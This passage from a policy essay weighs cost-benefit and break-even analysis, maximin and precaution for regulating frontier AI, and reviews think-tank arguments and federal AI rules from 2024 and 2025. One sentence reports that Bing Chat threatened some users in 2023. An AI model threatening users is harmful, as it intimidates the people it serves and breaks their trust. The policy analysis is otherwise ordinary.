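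An agency also has to show that the rule doesn't increase the risk, for example by driving development to less careful companies or countries. An increase of 1 in 50,000 would be as hard to detect as a decrease of the same size. Someone who wanted to speed up American AI could claim an equally small reduction in risk by arguing that careful developers would stay ahead. An agency can therefore use break-even analysis to answer the objection that a catastrophe is too improbable to matter, but not to determine which of two opposing policies reduces the risk.

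### When nobody can defend a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the risk from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Farber calls this deep uncertainty, gives runaway AI as an example, and warns that ignoring such outcomes can badly skew an analysis. Leaving a catastrophe out affects the total in the same way as giving it a probability of zero, which is no easier to defend than 1%.

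Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI poses a further difficulty, because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The Treasury already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism, and in 2024 they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The proposed method would give an agency better-documented guesses, though they would still be guesses.

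Break-even analysis can be used despite some uncertainty. In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), Sunstein, the former OIRA head, gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule should go ahead even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall. Likewise, a $10 billion AI rule would pass if experts agreed only that the risk of an AI catastrophe was at least 0.1% and that the rule would remove at least 2% of that risk. But Sunstein concludes that the method can't show whether a rule is justified if its benefits could be anything from zero upward.

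Maximin, the best-known alternative for such cases, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would take the second.

The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule reasonable only in special circumstances, and he named three conditions that together make the best case for it:

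- The chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

For frontier AI, the first condition arguably holds and extinction clearly meets the third. The second is the hardest to satisfy. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." He adds that if the gains were trivial, no one would need a special rule to decide. The loss of those gains is a strong objection to banning advanced AI, but a weaker one to a testing requirement that delays a model by a few weeks, because people give up much less. Whether maximin is reasonable therefore depends on how much the rule costs, so using it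 still requires part of a cost-benefit analysis.

Maximin also gives no reason to prefer either regulating or not regulating if both could end in human extinction. Without regulation, the worst case is that an American model causes extinction. With regulation, the worst case may be that a less careful country builds such a model first, or that humanity dies in a pandemic that AI could have stopped. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst case is very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also support eliminating it.

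The precautionary principle has a similar weakness. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures against irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges countries to regulate AI. Their premises are that AI has an unknown but nonzero probability of causing human extinction, and that extinction is irreversible.

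A nonzero probability of disaster is not enough to support that conclusion, because almost any policy has some remote chance of ending in one. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* argues that guarding against every risk would rule out every option, including inaction. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic helps, but applying it again requires a rough judgment of probability. The precautionary principle is more useful against the narrower claim that a government must wait for proof before it acts.

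### The cost-benefit case against regulating now

The legal scholar John McGinnis reaches the opposite conclusion from Druzin and colleagues. In his chapter *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he calls the case against current regulation for existential risk "overwhelming." He argues that such risks are neither imminent nor probable, which makes it hard to identify what a regulator should prohibit. He also argues that national rules might help hostile countries overtake democracies, and that an international ban would fail because nobody could verify that governments had stopped the forbidden research. He recommends subsidizing safer kinds of AI.

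The claim that the risks are not imminent has weakened most since 2022, because frontier models are now far more capable. The claim that they are improbable is not enough either, because even a small cut in probability can justify a $10 billion rule. McGinnis's point about foreign competitors is stronger. If other countries continue without restrictions, an American rule removes less of the risk, and it may increase the danger if those countries are less careful. His proposed subsidies are also close to the recommendations of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley. Someone could accept both calculations of what to spend on safety and still oppose a rule that restricts developers.

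### Waiting for better information

OMB suggested in 2003 that one response to uncertainty is to wait for more research. But Sunstein points out that delay has costs too, and that an agency without enough information to regulate usually can't calculate those costs either.

Waiting is most valuable when the alternative is irreversible. Suppose a company could release a model's weights now and produce $200 billion of benefits a year for ten years, but there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and will cause $50 trillion of damage. Ignoring discounting, immediate release has an expected value of $2 trillion minus $500 billion, or $1.5 trillion, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if a year of testing would reveal the danger with certainty, waiting is worth about $1.78 trillion, even after losing a year of benefits. If the tests detect only half of dangerous models, the advantage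 of waiting shrinks from $280 billion to about $40 billion. If the company could instead withdraw the model quickly and limit the damage to $1 trillion, the expected loss from immediate release would be only $10 billion, and a year's delay would not be worthwhile.

The same reasoning can support delaying regulation. A rule that drives a country's leading AI companies abroad may do damage that repealing it later can't undo, so an agency would have reason to learn more before issuing it. A temporary testing requirement is easier to reverse than the loss of an industry or the release of model weights.

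In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this idea to the spread of a new technology across the economy. In their model, each industry can switch to a technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. In their main example, that probability starts at 20%, and if the technology is disastrous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

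In the model, it is best for industries to adopt the technology slowly at first, with full adoption after about 40 years if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because it can do more damage. This holds only if the potential damage is larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm, and temporarily banning it in the most dangerous industries can be better than not regulating it.

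The timetable depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman recognize that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. Both seem plausible for AI. Developers have found many faults only after release, which favors limited early use, but a single frontier model might cause a catastrophe long before most industries adopt it.

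Whether an agency learns anything by waiting also depends on what companies have to disclose. Casper and colleagues report that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. They argue that governments that insist on strong evidence before regulating may never get it, because the companies they would regulate hold much of it. Rules that require companies to document and report risks are therefore worth considering early. They cost less than restrictions on release and are easier to repeal, and the reports would help an agency estimate how much a stricter rule could reduce the risk.

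## Demands for cost-benefit analysis of AI rules, and the analyses agencies have published

Much of the pressure for cost-benefit analysis of AI rules comes from think tanks that favor light regulation. Scholars at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, have argued for it since at least 2020. They write in their own names, and their filings state that the ideas are not official positions of the center. Adam Thierer has since moved to the R Street Institute and James Broughel to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, so similar arguments now come from several organizations.

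In *OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance*, Thierer (2020), then at Mercatus, called the draft of M-21-06, OMB's memorandum on AI regulation, essentially an extension of Circular A-4. He wanted agencies to weigh costs and benefits for any AI application they consider regulating. His default is "permissionless innovation," which lets people try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm. This sets a higher bar for regulation than Executive Order 12866, which requires only that a rule's benefits justify its costs. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the final memorandum reasoned but, as its title indicates, faulted it for taking some harms too lightly.

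Thierer prefers guidance and voluntary standards to binding rules, but he warned that these informal measures can lack the transparency of formal rulemaking. His warning applies to the White House's 2026 framework for testing frontier models, whose contents were still secret in September.

Later Mercatus work is less tied to the formal process. Marar (*Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, 2026) wants policymakers to weigh the benefits of new AI rules against their likely costs and to target concrete harms. Some filings don't ask for cost-benefit analysis. Stratmann (*Request for Information—Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) asks for lower compliance costs and faster approvals for tribal governments that use AI.

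### Proof of a problem

Broughel's *Rules for Robots* (2023), written while he was at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, sets out the most detailed test, drawing on Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 Circular A-4. Under this test, an agency should demonstrate that a problem exists, define the outcome it wants, list alternative solutions and rank them. To demonstrate the problem, the agency needs more than a few alarming examples. It has to show that the problem is substantial and usually systemic, explain its cause and support the explanation with evidence.

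Broughel's example is a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. If the cause is unrepresentative training data, a rule that makes auditors correct each mistake would not fix it. He also wants agencies to consider a wide range of options, and he lists nine for self-driving cars, including no action, voluntary testing guidelines, liability laws and a federal database of incidents.

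The American Action Forum, another think tank, proposes a stricter first step. It says regulators should prove a market failure "by documenting actual consumer harm," then explain why current law is inadequate, and then show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs.

These tests work well for harms that already happen often, such as those caused by biased hiring software, but badly for a catastrophe, because an agency can't document the harm until it is too late to prevent it. The agency could still meet the demand to show a market failure without a past disaster, because developers bear only part of the harm they may cause. If a company with $1 trillion in assets causes $50 trillion of damage, it can't pay for 98% of it, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful.

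### The exception for existential risk

Broughel supports cost-benefit analysis in general but warns that it can mislead when the risk is existential, because almost any cost looks worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He would rely instead on evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works. He also suggests cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost of different ways to reach the same goal.

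The warning is sound for a one-in-a-trillion risk multiplied by trillions of future lives. It is much weaker against the calculations of Shulman and Thornley or the break-even figures for a $10 billion rule, which count only Americans alive at the time. A 1% risk of catastrophe is also not remote, since homeowners routinely insure against fires that are less likely than that in any year. Doubts about the 1% estimate concern the evidence for it and give no reason to abandon the calculation.

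Broughel also compares prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and the wealth they create to cope with whatever goes wrong. In a table of eight scenarios for human-level AI, he rates resilience as the better choice in four and never rates prevention as clearly better, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But in those four, such AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy could achieve the desired result. Wherever regulation could be effective against a moderate or existential risk, his answer is "prevention or resilience." The count also gives each scenario equal weight, although progress since 2023 has made it much less plausible that human-level AI is impossible.

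Broughel's best argument for resilience is that restrictions could help hostile countries, which resembles McGinnis's argument. But he accepts strict rules where a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens, one of the risks that frontier models are tested for.

### Existing law as an alternative

Alden Abbott, a Mercatus scholar and former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* that existing law already covers most abuses of AI (Abbott 2024). As an example, he cites a Justice Department investigation of landlords who allegedly used software to fix rents. He opposes comprehensive federal rules, at least for now.

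The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization, gave more examples in comments to the White House science office in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle claims that its software automatically rejected older job applicants.

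These cases show that general laws can reach AI products that deceive or discriminate. But in each one, the authorities acted after the conduct had begun, against an identifiable company that could pay, and this kind of enforcement doesn't help much if the harm is a pandemic.

In an earlier filing, from 2023, ICLE compared AI to cameras, which need no general law because the law can punish secret filming or burglary directly. ICLE treated the weapons that governments restrict in advance as exceptions because they have few lawful uses. Frontier models have many lawful uses, so on this reasoning they belong with cameras. But governments also require advance approval for medicines and passenger aircraft, even though nearly all their uses are beneficial, because a failure can do so much damage. Medicines and aircraft are a better comparison for the most capable models, though cameras are a better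 one for most other AI.

ICLE also recommends waiting for better information before writing detailed rules, and its main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of space tourists for eight years unless a serious incident occurred, and it has extended the ban several times since. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping a large industry grow.

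But the agency kept its power to license launches and to protect the general public. The delay applied to rules protecting passengers, who had agreed to the risk. The same division for AI would let informed users risk using a faulty product and would still allow the government to control releases that endanger everyone else. The precedent therefore supports delaying many AI rules, but not rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

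### Lost innovation

ICLE's most specific request to OMB is to revise Circular A-4. The revision would require agencies that analyze AI rules to assess effects on innovation, including the entry of new companies, competition over time and the country's position against foreign rivals. The R Street Institute has similarly asked the Commerce Department to explain how paperwork could weaken small companies and open-source developers.

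The fullest argument about lost innovation is *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, which Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote for the Cato Institute in 2025. Levine counts the expense of administering a rule and the output people forgo in the short run, and the products that never appear in the long run. He gives no estimate of his own, but compares the United States with Europe, where the seven largest technology companies are together worth a twentieth of their American counterparts, and names regulation as a key cause. The comparison can't separate the effect of regulation from that of other differences, such as access to investment capital or the size of a market with one main language.

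Marar cites more direct evidence from a 2022 study, which found that 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the market after Europe's general privacy law took effect. He also cites an estimate of $55 billion in compliance costs for California's privacy law, but the estimate's count of affected businesses ranges from 15,643 to 570,066. Both laws cover companies of every size, but a frontier AI rule would cover perhaps a dozen developers with very large budgets. The argument about small companies therefore applies mainly to those that build on models the rule might keep off the market.

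Agencies already have to count forgone benefits as costs, so ICLE's request would mostly make them do it more thoroughly. That seems reasonable, but nobody can observe either a product that never appeared or a disaster that a rule prevented. An agency that gives weight to unmeasured lost innovation therefore has no good reason to ignore unmeasured lives saved.

A fair assessment would also include the ways rules help innovation. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, filed with the same White House office as ICLE's, argue that removing protections would not increase trust in AI. If people avoid products they distrust, some rules could speed up adoption, but EPIC's claim needs evidence as much as Levine's does.

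### Expiry dates

ICLE wants Congress to give every new AI regulation an expiry date or a mandatory periodic review. This is the easiest demand to accept. A rule that defines powerful models by the computing power used to train them may be out of date within a few years, and companies will object less to a requirement that expires unless the agency renews it.

If no catastrophe has happened by the time an agency reviews the rule, the agency can't tell from that alone whether the rule worked or was unnecessary. It could still check whether the required tests found dangerous capabilities and whether developers fixed them, so the rule should require developers to record both.

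The Mercatus Center has itself accepted a benefit that nobody could measure in advance. Its *HHS's Innovative New Sunset Regulation* discusses a health department rule to set expiry dates for the department's own regulations. It says the benefits are hard to anticipate because they could come from changes to nearly any rule, but that savings of 0.0025% of the department's spending, or about $25 million, would cover even a high estimate of the costs. An agency could use the same method, break-even analysis, for an AI rule. The health department's case is easier to check because the savings would at least be visible later.

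### How analysts estimate compliance costs

Compliance costs are easier to count than disasters averted, but estimates of them still vary widely. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) starts with California's official analysis of new privacy regulations. The regulations require businesses to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing and let consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans and jobs.

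The state's economists talked to people in the industry and estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, that is $6,768 per business, or $354 million for all 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law. They also calculated the cost if only a quarter or half of the businesses had to comply, and averaged the three results to get $207 million.

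Rinehart objects to the averaging and prefers the figure for full compliance. That figure is better as an upper limit than as a best guess, because the requirement covers only processing that poses a significant privacy risk. His other change, using a consultant's rate of $148 an hour, is more persuasive because many small businesses would have to hire consultants. It raises the cost per business to $17,760.

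His ten-year totals appear to contain an arithmetic error. He puts the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, using a 2% discount rate. But the first year costs $207 million and each later year $31 million to $62 million, which adds up to less than $800 million even without discounting. The discounted range should be about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion. His total for the rules on automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, is also about ten times what the yearly figures imply.

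Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours for the California rules and for a Commerce Department proposal on reporting by AI developers.

| Hours per company in the first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
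| Commerce reporting proposal | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

He concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but the chatbots' answers give only mixed support for this. All three chatbots' estimates of what California's rules would cost in later years were higher than the state's. For the Commerce proposal, however, ChatGPT's figure is below the official one and Grok's is close to it. The answers are also guesses by language models, and nobody checked them against what companies spend.

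Rinehart's better evidence is a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates. Agencies had not converted hours into dollars in 76 of them. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors in both directions suggest that official estimates are unreliable, but not that they are always too low.

### The federal rules

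Four federal rules from 2024 and 2025 show how unsettled regulation in this area has been.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Health department, January 2024 | Health-record software must show users how its predictive tools were built and tested | The department proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 |
| Commerce, January 2024 | Cloud providers must verify customers' identities and report large AI training runs by foreigners | Proposed, and not final as of March 2025 |
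| Commerce, September 2024 | Developers of powerful models must report to the government every quarter | Proposed, but President Trump repealed the order behind it in January 2025 |
| Commerce, January 2025 | Exporters need licenses for advanced chips and some model weights | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |

The cloud rule has an older basis than the reporting rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) carries out an order President Trump issued on January 19, 2021, so the repeal of President Biden's AI order did not remove the basis for customer checks. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of 2024, but *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule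 as a proposal in March 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly and burdensome and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

An official cost estimate can contain little detail. For the reporting rule, according to Rinehart, Commerce expected the quarterly survey to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for zero to 15 companies, and gave no dollar figure. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists used for lawyers, those hours would cost about $500,000 a year.

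Industry groups told Commerce that an estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Her figure deserves little weight because she does not run a frontier AI company, but even the top of her range comes to only about $12 million a year for 15 companies. Over ten years, at a 7% discount rate, that cost has a present value of about $86 million. The rule would break even if it reduced the probability of the catastrophe used in the earlier calculation by about 1 in 11 million.

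The low threshold does not prove that the rule would have passed. A report can prevent harm only if officials notice a danger in it and have the power to act. Commerce would have had to explain how that would happen, and its explanation would have mattered far more than whether the survey takes 5,000 hours or 15,000.

The export rule was harder for outsiders to challenge because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual requirement for public comment and from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A chip maker that disagreed with Commerce about lost sales therefore had no ordinary way to challenge the analysis in court.

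### When benefits have no number

Agencies often leave costs or benefits unquantified outside AI as well. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) cites an OMB report on 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer federal money. For 11 of the 30 (36.7%), agencies "did not quantify either costs or benefits," which could mean that both figures were missing or that at least one was. On either reading, requiring full quantification would hold AI rules to a standard that many other major rules do not meet.

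According to the same article, Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, argue that missing numbers "may be leading to both under- and over-regulation." An agency can defend a wasteful rule by pointing to unmeasured benefits, or drop a worthwhile rule because only its costs have a dollar figure.

The health department's reversal shows why this matters. When an agency repeals a transparency rule, it counts the avoided compliance costs as savings and the users' loss of information as a cost. If it never estimates what that information is worth, it can claim that the benefits justify the rule when issuing it and deny this when repealing it. Both analyses would look complete, even though the conclusion changed because of the administration's views rather than new evidence about patients. A break-even figure would make such a reversal harder to hide. If the agency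 had first said that the rule had to prevent ten serious medical errors a year to be worthwhile, it would have to explain in the repeal why the rule prevents fewer.

The Regulatory Review accepts that agencies can't put a dollar value on everything, but criticizes those that fail to use evidence they have. By that standard, Commerce deserves criticism for omitting a dollar figure from its reporting proposal, because wage data were available and the calculation would have taken minutes. It would deserve less criticism for declining to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Critics can fairly ask for a break-even figure, a comparison with voluntary reporting and an explanation of how the reports would lead to action, all of which an agency could provide without knowing that probability.
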